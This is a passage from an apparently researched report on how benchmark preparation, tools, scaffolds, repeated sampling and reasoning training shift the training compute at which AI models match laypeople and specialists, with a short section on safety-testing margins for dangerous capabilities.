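Heavy fine-tuning might hide real differences between models, much as an intensive course before an exam might bring good and mediocre students to the same mark, but for MMLU there is also evidence that doesn't depend on fine-tuning. Normally a model sees four lettered options and chooses a letter. In a *cloze* test it sees only the question, and researchers take the answer it rates as the most likely continuation. When MMLU was given in this form, the newer models' advantage fell from 7 points to less than one. ARC and HellaSwag, two other tests,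 normally use the cloze form and showed almost no advantage for newer models. When the researchers rewrote them as lettered multiple choice, an advantage of 11 to 12 points appeared. Newer models were better at handling lettered options, but there was little sign that they knew more.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) also suggests that the form of a question can matter as much as its content. It follows a single model through pretraining and tests it on factual questions in different forms. The model became competent at sentence completion after 70,000 training steps, at ordinary multiple choice after 99,000, and at negated multiple choice only after 868,000. If each step used about the same compute, negated multiple choice required about 12 times as much training compute as sentence completion.

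The objection is harder to dismiss for GSM8K. There is no cloze comparison, and training on 600,000 mathematics problems gives models practice in mathematics as well as in the test's layout. Equal scores afterwards might mean that the older models gained mathematical skill that the newer ones had already learned. That skill would still count as ability in a forecast of what models can do.

In either case, a curve that combines old and new models is unreliable. Suppose scores rise by 15 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, as in the invented example. An advantage of 7 points then looks like the effect of 3 times as much compute, and an advantage of 19 points like the effect of 19 times as much. A researcher who took the lay crossing point from older models and the specialist crossing point from newer ones would make the human range look narrower by 0.5 orders of magnitude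 in the first case and 1.3 in the second, because test preparation, rather than compute, would account for part of the models' rise from the lay score to the specialist score.

Estimates of progress in methods have the same weakness. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues drew a line through the best scores at each level of training compute, first for the older models and then for all of them. The area between the two lines measures how much the newer models improved on the older. Giving all the models the same preparation reduced this area from 0.18 to 0.03 on MMLU and from 0.42 to 0.08 on GSM8K. If that holds more widely, much of the apparent gain in pretraining efficiency on these tests comes from preparation that older models could also have had.

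### Preparation without a training set

The study covers models released up to mid-2024. Its method needs suitable practice material, which many tests don't have, and the choice of material also affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small mathematical model separately on four sets of 1,000 examples, and its accuracy on MATH problems varied by more than 16 per cent depending on the set.

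One proposed method needs only one labelled question. Reinforcement learning on that question first teaches the model the expected form of answer. The model then answers the test's other questions many times without seeing the correct answers, and training rewards it for matching its most common answer to each question. Changing the first question altered the result by less than 1 per cent. Models also did about equally well on questions held back from training, so they had not merely adapted to particular questions.

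Wang and Heckel applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several versions that other researchers had fine-tuned to reason better. In published results, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher than the base model. After all the models had received the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared. Some of the original gap may come from differences in testing, since the published scores came from separate papers. The prepared base model has also had reinforcement learning of its own, so the result shows that a small amount of preparation can achieve most of what the more elaborate fine-tuning did on these tests, not that fine-tuning was useless.

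One version, which had learned from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel take this as a sign that a strong model can pass on reasoning ability, not just familiarity with the test. The result is also some evidence that equal preparation doesn't erase every difference between models.

They also tried the method on diagnosis from hospital records, and report that it brought models to an accuracy comparable to that of human doctors. Base models with the same pretraining had scored low when tested directly. A chart of unprepared models would therefore have put the training compute needed to match specialists above what these models used, while a chart of prepared models would put it at or near that amount.

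Which chart is right depends partly on how the people prepared. Someone who takes a multiple-choice test has usually seen many others, and a doctor has spent years making diagnoses from this sort of record, so it seems fair to let models become familiar with a test's format before comparing them with such people. Cloze testing would remove the problem of lettered options, but the people could see the options, so their scores would no longer be comparable with the models' scores. Giving a model hundreds of thousands of practice problems is harder to justify when the human baseline is a layperson who had none. A curve for models prepared that heavily describes specialists in one task, and it may reach the human score at far less training compute than a general-purpose model would need.

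## Tools, scaffolds and the choice of system to compare with people

A person may have a calculator, a web browser or time for a second attempt, and developers can give a model the same things. The training compute at which models match people therefore depends on which system counts as "the model" and on what the people were allowed to use.

### How a model learns to call a tool

A language model only produces text, so another program has to operate the tool. When the model writes a request in a set format, the program pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result into the text and lets the model continue. In an example from *Toolformer* (Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023), the model is writing that 400 of 1,400 participants passed a test. It writes a calculator request for 400 / 1400, receives 0.29 and continues with "29%".

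The model also has to learn when a request is worth making. Schick and colleagues had GPT-J, a model with 6.7 billion parameters, produce its own training material:

1. Guided by a few examples, the model inserts possible tool requests into ordinary web text.
2. A program runs the requests and collects the results.
3. The researchers keep a request only if its result makes the next words easier to predict, which they express as L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ τ. Here L⁺ is the model's prediction error when it sees both the request and the result. L⁻ is its error without the result, either with or without the request, whichever is lower. The threshold τ sets how much a result must help.
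4. The model trains on the same text with the useful requests and results inserted.

This takes little human labour but a great deal of text. More than a million documents yielded only a few thousand useful calculator requests.

The finished model, Toolformer, could use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. The table gives some of its scores in per cent.

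| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools switched off | Toolformer | GPT-3 (175 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-REx (facts) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| MAWPS (arithmetic word problems) | 9.9 | 15.0 | 44.0 | 19.8 |
| Dateset (dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much training compute as GPT-J. Davidson and colleagues therefore put Toolformer's gain on those tests above 20. On TriviaQA and two similar tests, Toolformer beat only the 66-billion-parameter OPT, which took about 7 times as much training compute as GPT-J, so the gain there is above 7.

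The tools do not account for all of this, since Toolformer beat GPT-3 on ASDiv even with its tools switched off. Schick and colleagues suspect that training on many calculator requests and results improved the model's own arithmetic. On T-REx, Toolformer nearly always used the question-answering system, which is itself a language model fine-tuned to answer factual questions. Toolformer's training compute does not include the compute used to train that system.

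The date questions ask, for example, what day of the week it was 30 days ago. Answering requires today's date, which a model can get from the calendar but not from pretraining. Among the models without tools, larger ones scored lower, with GPT-J at 3.9 per cent, OPT at 1.3 and GPT-3 at 0.8. These models come from different families, but their scores give no reason to think that more pretraining would ever produce the 27.3 per cent achieved with the calendar. "Above 20" is therefore not a real compute multiple here.

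The translation test asked questions in six languages about a passage in English. Toolformer scored slightly higher in every language with its tools than without them. However, its fine-tuning text had weakened its command of some languages, and in German, Chinese and Arabic it scored below the original GPT-J. In Spanish it scored 20.6 per cent to GPT-3's 3.4, mainly because GPT-3 often failed to answer in English as instructed. A mechanical comparison would have produced another gain above 20, but Davidson and colleagues recorded no significant improvement.

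Schick and colleagues repeated the training with four smaller models and three of the tools. Models with fewer than about 775 million parameters did about as well without tools as with them, except with the search engine, which was easier to use. The gain from tools therefore starts near 1 and grows with scale. The scale at which tools begin to help is probably below the human range on most tests. For instance, MMLU scores only begin to rise above guessing at about GPT-J's training compute.

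### Acting in a loop

Toolformer could make only one tool request per question. Longer tasks need a scaffold, a program that runs the model in a loop. The scaffold shows the model its goal and what has happened so far, and the model writes a plan or its next action. The scaffold carries out the action and adds the result to the record. If the action failed, the model can try something else. The loop ends when the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

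*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) built such a loop around GPT-3 so that it could answer questions with a text-only web browser. At each step the model received the question, part of the current page and a summary of its past actions. It could search, follow a link, scroll, or save a quotation. After at most 100 actions, it wrote an answer from its saved quotations. GPT-3 could not use the browser's commands at first, so the researchers fine-tuned it on about 6,000 human demonstrations.

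Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 13 for WebGPT on long answers. The estimate compares browsing models trained on different numbers of demonstrations, so it doesn't measure the gain from adding a browser. Using eight times as many demonstrations improved the answers more than moving from 13 to 175 billion parameters did. Nakano and colleagues' trends roughly agree. They used a score that was a reward model's prediction of what people would prefer. Doubling the demonstrations added 0.13 to this score, and doubling the parameters added about 0.09. Three doublings of the demonstrations are therefore worth 4.3 doublings of the parameters, a factor of 20.

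The higher figure, above 220, comes from TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions. The smallest WebGPT, with 760 million parameters, wrote four answers to each question and submitted the one its reward model rated highest. It beat the largest GPT-3 on the share of answers that were true and on the share that were both true and informative.

Nakano and colleagues report that the share of true and informative answers rose with model size for WebGPT but not for GPT-3, with either of two prompts. They attribute this to GPT-3's training objective, predicting human writing, which rewards a model for repeating popular errors and would do so even with unlimited data and compute. GPT-3 without tools may therefore never reach the small WebGPT's score, however much training compute is used, which would leave the compute-equivalent gain undefined. The two systems were also scored differently, WebGPT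 by people and GPT-3 by an automatic measure.

### Searching through possible attempts

A simple loop follows one path, so an early mistake can spoil the rest. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) describes a scaffold, LATS, that keeps a tree of alternatives and can return to any earlier point. At each step the model proposes several actions, the program tries them, and the model rates how promising each result looks. The program then follows a path to its end and uses the outcome to update the ratings along it. After a failure, the model writes a comment on what went wrong, which it can use in later attempts.

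To decide which position to explore next, the program calculates

V + w √( ln N_parent / N ).

V is the position's average rating so far, N is the number of times the search has visited it, and N_parent is the number of visits to the position before it. The first term favours positions with high ratings, and the second favours positions the search has rarely visited. The constant w sets the balance between the two terms.

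On HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in this scaffold beat GPT-4 with ordinary solved examples in its prompt. OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, but common estimates give GPT-4 about ten times as much as GPT-3.5, so Davidson and colleagues put the compute-equivalent gain above 10. The search used up to five candidates at each of eight levels and made two model calls for each candidate, which took about 80 times the inference compute of a single answer.

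They also calculated a gain of 400 on HotpotQA, a test of questions that require several facts, but called it very uncertain. LATS scored 39 points more than ReAct, a scaffold that follows a single path. They estimated the slope of score against training compute from only two plainly prompted models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were 15 points apart, which gives 10^(39/15) ≈ 400. Zhou and colleagues mention that the environment in these experiments gave access to the correct answer. If a system can retry after learning that its answer was wrong, its score isn't comparable with that of a person who answers once.

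*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (Gai, Block and Risteski, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why such a simple program should help a capable model. For example, suppose a model can determine whether a road leads directly from one town to another. A scaffold can query the model about each road in turn, keep a list of the towns reached and so find out whether any route connects two distant towns. Without the scaffold, the model would have to work this out within its fixed number of layers. Gai and colleagues prove that a transformer with only a short chain of thought cannot do so for every map, even if the transformer's size grows moderately with the map. The proof assumes a widely believed but unproven conjecture that shallow circuits of a certain kind cannot solve every problem in a class that includes route-finding.

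In practice, the limit is not absolute. Larger models and longer chains of thought closed the gap in experiments. In one test on competition mathematics, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 43.6 per cent using a scaffold that made 85 calls per problem and combined many attempted solutions into better ones. A copy trained on transcripts of the scaffold's work levelled off near 36 per cent when it answered in one pass, but a model with 4 billion parameters and the same training closed the gap. If both sizes of model saw the same amount of text in pretraining, the scaffold was equivalent to using about 2.4 times as much training compute. This gain is measured against models that had already learned from the scaffold, so it would probably be larger against models without that training.

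### When no bare model can do the task

Many scaffolds let a model do things that no model of any size can do without tools or scaffolding, such as search the web or play Minecraft, so the compute-equivalent gain of these scaffolds is undefined.

Davidson and colleagues suggest two remedies. Researchers could look for more tests like HumanEval, where a bare model can compete with an agent (a model in a loop that lets it act), but these exist in only a few fields. They could also compare scaffolds with each other. This means testing models of several sizes in the simplest scaffold that lets them attempt the task, and using those scores as the baseline curve. The result measures how much a better scaffold improves on a basic one, but not the benefit of having a scaffold at all.

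In an experiment close to this, METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, tested versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 195 tasks, such as building a web server, repairing a faulty computer and answering research questions. The basic scaffold let a model run commands and Python programs. More elaborate versions added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them.

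| GPT-4 system | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model, basic scaffold with examples | 5% (± 2) |
| June 2023 release, basic scaffold | 30% (± 6) |
| June 2023 release, all tools and reward model | 38% (± 6) |

OpenAI's fine-tuning added about 26 points by METR's unrounded figures. METR's further work added 8 points, which was not statistically significant. With the most elaborate scaffold, moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 added about as much as OpenAI's fine-tuning had.

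These scores can be roughly converted into compute-equivalent gains. If the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 represents a tenfold increase in training compute, and scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, OpenAI's fine-tuning had a gain of about 10 and METR's scaffold a gain of 10^(8/26) ≈ 2. The scaffold's gain could also be 1, meaning no improvement, because the 8-point difference may be due to chance. Neither figure is precise, because the two models probably differed in more than compute.

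METR says its results could be too high, since it spent only a day or two on prompts for the pretrained model and chose some task families because a related model had already succeeded at part of them. Both choices would exaggerate differences. The results could also be too low, since METR could fine-tune the models only through OpenAI's public service and left many obvious techniques untried. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

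A scaffold can also make a model worse. Two popular scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model. METR could not use LATS because it relies on several submissions with feedback on each, and METR's tasks allowed only one. The gain above 10 on HumanEval may therefore not carry over to work where a mistake is final.

### Harnesses around newer models

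Scaffolds, also called harnesses, can still make a large difference to newer models. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked various models, most of them stronger than GPT-5.4-mini, to write harnesses for it. The test questions were about what characters in a story or scene believe, want or will do. The models writing the harnesses could see 5 per cent of the questions with their answers, and could use any method that did not retrain GPT-5.4-mini. The best harness raised its average accuracy from 49 to 91 per cent.

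Longer reasoning explained little of the improvement. The best harnesses sorted questions by type, enforced the answer format and used ordinary code for much of the work. One test, BigToM, was so regular that a harness could reduce it to rules. Such a score depends on another model's understanding of the test as well as on GPT-5.4-mini's ability. As with Orca, the small model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the models that helped it.

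The harnesses added fewer points to Gemini-3.5-flash, which was the stronger model without them. If the compute-equivalent gain were also smaller for stronger models, harnesses would lower the training compute needed to match laypeople more than the compute needed to match specialists, and so widen the human range. But a smaller gain in points may not mean a smaller compute-equivalent gain, because each point may take more compute to gain near the maximum score.

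### Three systems to compare with people

Forecasters who want to predict the effect of more pretraining have good reason to compare people with bare models. Bare models' scores do not change when someone invents a better scaffold, and they show most clearly how ability depends on training compute. But pretrained GPT-4 completed only 5 per cent of METR's tasks, even with a basic scaffold and examples. The training compute at which such models match people would therefore be a large overestimate of the compute needed to do the work.

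The product as shipped is the natural choice for questions about AI's effects on jobs, because it is what customers and employers use. Its developer has also had strong reasons to fine-tune it well. METR had difficulty improving on OpenAI's fine-tuning, which suggests that, at least for GPT-4 in 2023, the shipped model was not far below what a moderate effort could reach. But developers add tools and revise the fine-tuning from one product to the next, so a curve through the products' scores mixes the effects of these changes with the effect of training compute.

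Testing the best-equipped system against people comes closest to showing what a given amount of training compute makes possible. This comparison suits questions about danger and about the earliest date at which AI could match a specialist. However, improving the system has no obvious stopping point. Qian and colleagues' harnesses show how closely a system can be tailored to one particular test, and a search method like LATS can multiply the compute used for each answer by 80.

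On tasks that require action, a model needs some kind of scaffold before it can be compared with people. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), for example, compares people with agents on 170 tasks. To draw a scaling curve, it seems best to give every model the same simple scaffold and put similar effort into its prompt. The best-equipped system can then provide a second crossing point, at lower training compute. If both human lines have a second crossing point, the range of compute between the lines can be measured with the simple scaffold and again with the best equipment, which shows whether better equipment narrows it.

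### What the people had

Tools change people's scores too. In the earlier invented example, a layperson scores 35 per cent, bare models reach that score at 10²⁴ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in training compute adds 15 percentage points. Suppose a calculator gives models a constant compute-equivalent gain of 10 and raises the layperson's score to 50 per cent.

| | Person without calculator | Person with calculator |
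|---|---|---|
| Model without calculator | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Model with calculator | 10²³ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |

If people and models both have a calculator, models match people at the same training compute as when neither has one. If only the models have one, the compute needed is ten times lower, and if only the people have one, it is ten times higher. In practice, the effects will rarely cancel exactly, because a tool may help people much more or less than it helps models.

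Nakano and colleagues matched conditions when they compared WebGPT's answers with those of the people who had demonstrated the task. These contractors used nearly the same browser as the model, with the same information and actions. They took about 15 minutes per demonstration and usually had at least an undergraduate degree. They were paid by the hour rather than by the answer, so they had less reason to rush. Human judges preferred the largest WebGPT model's answers to the contractors' 56 per cent of the time.

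They preferred its answers to the highest-voted replies on Reddit, where the questions came from, 69 per cent of the time. Nakano and colleagues trust this comparison less because Reddit users want simple, original explanations and many questions there attract only a few careless replies. The demonstrators had clear instructions and put in more consistent effort.

Even the comparison with demonstrators was unequal, because WebGPT wrote 64 answers and submitted the one its reward model rated highest, while each person wrote only one. Judges preferred the best of 64 to a single answer from the same model 68 per cent of the time. If preferences combine as they do in the reward model, a single WebGPT answer would have beaten a demonstrator's only about 37 per cent of the time. The same training compute would then be enough to match people with 64 attempts but not with one.

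Whether the extra attempts are fair depends on the purpose of the comparison. Running a model again usually costs little, so a forecast of what employers could automate should include them. A comparison of skill should give both sides similar chances to check and revise their work, such as letting both run their code in a programming test. Neither should get to retry after the examiner marks an answer wrong, unless the real task offers such feedback. Evaluators should also report whether people had enough time and a reason to do well, because low scores from a hurried or poorly motivated group make the estimated training compute at which models match people too low.

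### A margin for later improvements

Safety testers usually want to know whether anyone could use a model to cause serious harm. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing it with the best enhancements available, because testing the pretrained model alone can miss abilities that cheap additions would bring out. METR's results support this, since a dangerous ability might seem almost absent in a model that lacks fine-tuning or has a poorly chosen scaffold.

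Even a thorough test gives only a lower bound on a model's ability, because someone may later find a better technique. Davidson and colleagues therefore propose a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of ability considered dangerous. They cite the example of Anthropic's 2023 policy, under which a model passes a task if it succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts, and reaches the threshold for concern if it passes half the tasks.

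The buffer can also be expressed in training compute. If well-equipped models reach a dangerous score at 10²⁶ FLOP, and later techniques might bring a further tenfold compute-equivalent gain, protective measures should begin at 10²⁵ FLOP. A narrow margin may be too small, even though METR improved only slightly on OpenAI's fine-tuning. METR warns that developers may have done less to improve the abilities relevant to serious threats than those its tasks measured, which would leave more room for easy gains.

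The margin needed also depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can monitor its use and block dangerous enhancements. Davidson and colleagues note that this may reduce the need for a margin. The company can't do this once it has published the model's parameters or someone has stolen them. Eli and Joel, who studied the question for SaferAI's risk-assessment work, therefore argue that assessments of open or stolen models should allow for later enhancements. They tried to estimate how quickly such enhancements improve, but concluded that the data were insufficient. They called for experiments on how well different enhancements combine, and for direct tests of dangerous abilities instead of measures of general compute-equivalent gains.

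## Reasoning training and extra computation per answer

Anyone who can run a model can improve its answers by using more inference compute on each one. The simplest methods involve running an unchanged model many times and choosing among its attempts. Since late 2024, developers have also trained models to reason at length before they answer. Both approaches let a model match people with less training compute but require more inference compute per answer.

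### Many attempts at one question

A model chooses each token partly at random, so it can write a different solution every time. Suppose it solves a problem in 1 per cent of its attempts. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63 per cent for 100 attempts and over 99.9 per cent for 1,000. Picking out a correct solution is then harder than generating one.

Majority voting, which picks the most common final answer, needs no judge, but it works only when the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If a model finds the right answer 30 per cent of the time, a large vote almost always succeeds when its mistakes are scattered, but almost always fails when it gives the same wrong answer 40 per cent of the time.

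In *best-of-n*, the system submits whichever of n attempts a verifier rates highest. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, introduced the GSM8K test and trained verifiers for it in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a GPT-3 model, the generator, on about 7,500 problems with worked solutions.
2. Have it write 100 solutions to each problem, and label each solution by whether its final answer is right.
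3. Train a second model on these labels to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier chose one. Together, a generator and a verifier of 6 billion parameters each solved more problems than a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to answer once. Davidson and colleagues therefore put the compute-equivalent gain above 26. Training the verifier took about 0.05 per cent of pretraining compute, but each answer took 200 times as much compute as writing a single solution, because the generator wrote 100 solutions and the verifier read them all.

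The small system uses about eight times as much compute per answer as even the much larger model, but it took 3 × 10²³ FLOP less to train. If a solution is about 200 tokens long, the extra compute per answer would cancel that saving after roughly 650 million problems.

The gain is also partly due to how slowly scores rise with model size. Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated the fine-tuned models' scores and estimated that a model would need about 10¹⁶ parameters, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 has, to solve 80 per cent of the problems in one attempt.

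Scores rose with the number of attempts per problem up to about 400, then fell. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier rates highly. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. They take this as a sign that verifiers often rely on rough clues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly.

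Computer programs are easier to check because a system can run them. AlphaCode writes up to a million programs for each problem and discards those that fail the example tests in the problem statement. It groups the rest by how they behave on further tests, then submits one from each of the ten largest groups. The 300-million-parameter version with a million attempts beat the 9-billion-parameter version with 1,000 attempts, even though the larger model had taken about 100 times as much compute to train. Davidson and colleagues conclude that making 1,000 times as many attempts gave a compute-equivalent gain of more than 100. If the programs were of similar length, the smaller model's million attempts took about 33 times as much inference compute as the larger model's thousand, because the smaller model needs about a thirtieth as much compute per token.

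AlphaCode performed at roughly the level of the median competitor on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes mass sampling and filtering as essential to good performance. AlphaCode's training compute was therefore enough to match the median competitor with a vast number of attempts per problem, but a model that wrote one program per problem would need more training compute.

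### The exchange rate between training and inference

In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) estimated how much inference compute can replace a given amount of training compute while keeping performance the same. They drew on five techniques, including AlphaCode's repeated sampling and a search method for the board game Hex. The table gives their estimates in orders of magnitude.

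| Kind of task | Extra inference compute | Training compute saved |
|---|---|---|
| Most language tasks that don't depend on specific facts or very narrow skills | 1 to 2 | about 1 |
| Tasks that involve sequential reasoning or divide into easier parts | 2 to 3 | about 2 |
| Tasks with cheap checking and many cheap attempts, such as programming or formal proofs | 5 to 6 | 3 to 4 |

The last row is the least certain, because it extends a fitted curve over twice the range of the data. It also assumes that a problem counts as solved if any attempt is correct. When AlphaCode could submit only ten programs, the possible saving shrank to one order of magnitude of training compute in exchange for about 1.45 orders of magnitude more inference compute. On Minerva's mathematics problems, extra attempts eventually stopped helping even when one correct attempt was enough.

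Whether it is worth trading training compute for more compute per answer depends on how often people use the model. Villalobos and Atkinson imagine 300 million people who each request a 1,000-token answer every day. Answering them for a year takes about ten times as much compute as efficiently training a model of GPT-3's size. If a developer cut training compute by 90% and used ten times as much compute for each answer, total compute for the year would be about nine times as high. For a single demonstration of what AI can do, the same trade would save nearly 90% of the compute.

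Developers of widely used products therefore often make the opposite trade, training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla study recommended. This can reduce inference compute by about 0.7 orders of magnitude while increasing training compute by 1.2. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, estimates that models have been shrinking by about 40 per cent a year relative to the size Chinchilla's rule would give. Such models used more training compute than they needed to reach their scores, so a curve fitted to them will overestimate the training compute at which models match people.

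The same analysis gives a more recent estimate of how many extra inference tokens make up for less training compute. It averages the ten best scores at each level of training compute and each budget of inference tokens. To score 70 per cent on GPQA Diamond, models in one band of training compute needed about 111,300 tokens, and models with a tenth as much training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla calls this a difference of 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is a factor of 14, which is nearer 1.2. Both figures fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range for most language tasks. The averages combine models with different training methods, so they are only a rough check.

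### Questions beyond a model's reach

Extra computation does little for problems the model almost never solves. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, measured this with a version of Google's PaLM 2 on 500 MATH problems. They fine-tuned the model to revise its own answers, trained a verifier to rate individual steps, and sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved them in 2,048 attempts.

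Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy problems, while a mixture of revisions and fresh attempts worked best on harder ones. Choosing the mixture by difficulty matched ordinary best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the compute, not counting the compute needed to assess each problem's difficulty.

Snell and colleagues then asked whether a fixed amount of compute would do more good in pretraining or in answering. Suppose a developer makes a model M times larger and trains it on the same text. Training and inference then both take M times as much compute. If the developer keeps the smaller model and spends the same total, it can use k times as much compute on each answer, where

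k = M + 3(M − 1) / R.

R is the number of tokens the model will generate in use, not counting extra attempts, divided by the number it processed in training. The 3 appears because training takes six operations per parameter per token and inference takes two.

Their larger model had about 14 times as many parameters. The formula then gives these budgets for the smaller one:

| R | Compute per answer for the smaller model |
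|---|---|
| 0.16 (light use) | about 258 times |
| 0.79 | about 63 times |
| 22 (heavy use) | about 16 times |

On easy and medium problems, the small model with extra computation generally did better than the larger one, at least under light use. On the hardest problems, extra computation helped very little and more pretraining worked better. Under heavy use, more pretraining was often better on the harder problems as a whole. The comparison favours the small model because the larger one answered only once, and a few extra attempts would probably have improved its score too.

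Extra attempts can therefore give a gain of 14 on medium problems and almost none on hard ones. How this changes the width of the human range depends on which problems separate specialists from laypeople. If models near the specialist level still almost never solve those problems, extra attempts will lower the training compute needed to match laypeople more than the compute needed to match specialists, which will widen the range.

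But larger models can solve more problems at least occasionally, so there are more problems on which extra reasoning can help them. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two open models that OpenAI released on the same day. The larger was trained with about nine times as much compute. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, each additional token of reasoning raised the larger model's score by about five times as many points as the smaller model's. On tau2-bench, which tests the use of tools in conversation, the smaller model gained more per token. Extra reasoning may therefore narrow the human range on difficult tests and widen it on easier ones, although two models are too few to establish a rule.

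### Training a model to reason

A model that makes separate attempts at a problem can't use one attempt to improve another. In a single long chain of thought, it can notice a mistake, go back and try another approach. Users can prompt a model to reason this way, but models rarely do it well without training.

*Reasoning training* usually uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several chains of thought for each problem, the program checks their final answers, and reinforcement learning makes the successful chains more likely. Many developers first fine-tune the model on written examples of reasoning. During reasoning training, models learn to break problems into parts, correct their mistakes and continue for thousands of tokens. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, was the first widely known model of this kind.

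Part of the benefit may be that models solve on the first attempt problems they could already solve within several attempts. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* tested this in chess, where a program can check every move. The researchers trained small transformers on records of human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning written in chess moves, and then used reinforcement learning on puzzles. Reinforcement learning steadily raised the share of puzzles the models solved on the first attempt. For the larger models, the share they solved at least once in 16 attempts hardly changed.

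On easy puzzles, the training mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that had been almost absent, but it also reinforced some wrong ones. If language models behave similarly, the gain from reasoning training will look smaller when every model compared gets 16 attempts and a reliable checker.

### Epoch AI's estimate

In an August 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training. They used the method described earlier, which compares a reasoning model's score with an S-shaped curve fitted to OpenAI's GPT models.

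On GPQA Diamond, the curve reached the score of o1-high (o1 at its highest reasoning effort) at about nine times GPT-4o's training compute. Ho and Berg repeated the calculation for o1-preview, o1-medium and o3-high, and for two mathematics tests, the hardest level of MATH and OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of an American competition). They also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gains ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. Reasoning training probably added less than 20 per cent to the models' training compute.

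Ho and Berg could roughly divide the gain for the Claude models, because users can switch Claude 3.7's "extended thinking" on or off. They treated the improvement with thinking off as the effect of training, and the further improvement with thinking on as the effect of extra inference compute. The two contributed about equally on a logarithmic scale, so a tenfold total gain would mean a factor of about 3 from each.

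Claude 3.7 wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even with thinking off, and extended thinking multiplied its output by a further 10 to 20. If these factors multiply, a gain of about 10 required 20 to 60 times as much inference compute, or 1.3 to 1.8 orders of magnitude. This trade-off is close to the one Villalobos and Atkinson had estimated for older techniques.

Reasoning helped on a wide range of tests. Reasoning models had essentially no advantage on about 10 per cent of the tests Ho and Berg examined, but they led by more than five percentage points on most of the others. They did little better at writing fiction or on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg suspect that reasoning training works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics. They add that such tasks are overrepresented in standard tests, so the results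 may overstate how much reasoning helps with ordinary work.

Their estimate has several weaknesses:

- **The model pairs are guesses.** If o3 started from the newer GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, its gain includes other improvements and is too high. The research firm SemiAnalysis claims that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all share GPT-4o's pretraining, which would support the pairing. For the Claude models, Ho and Berg rely on Anthropic's description of Claude 3.7 as an upgraded Claude 3.5.
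- **There are few data points.** They could not fit a good curve for Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok, and had no compute figures for Gemini.
- **The curve ignores other progress.** Newer GPT models also benefited from better pretraining methods, which makes the curve too steep and the gain too low.
- **The gain depends on the thinking budget.** Versions of Claude 3.7 with larger budgets tended to have larger gains, so no single number describes the training.

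Some of these errors raise the estimate and others lower it. A factor of 10 seems a reasonable central value for mathematics and science tests in the first year of reasoning models, but the range from 1 to 100 is too wide to give a precise estimate for any particular test. On GPQA, even a ninefold gain would move the crossing points by almost an order of magnitude.

### Paying for each answer

Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI governance, argues that an even division attributes too much of the improvement to training. He plotted Claude 3.7's scores against the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through them. Claude 3.5's score was slightly below the line. The vertical gap between that score and the line is how much better Claude 3.7 did with the same number of tokens, and Ord counts only this gap as the benefit of training.

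By this measure, longer reasoning accounts for 28 of the 34 points gained on the hardest level of MATH, 15 of 24 on GPQA Diamond and 45 of 49 on OTIS Mock AIME. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every later use, but longer reasoning adds a cost to every question. Ord concludes that most of the gain from reasoning models carries this recurring cost.

Ord's conclusion fits a general rule he gave earlier. His Forethought essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* suggests that increasing inference compute tenfold often helps as much as increasing pretraining compute by a factor of 3 to 10.

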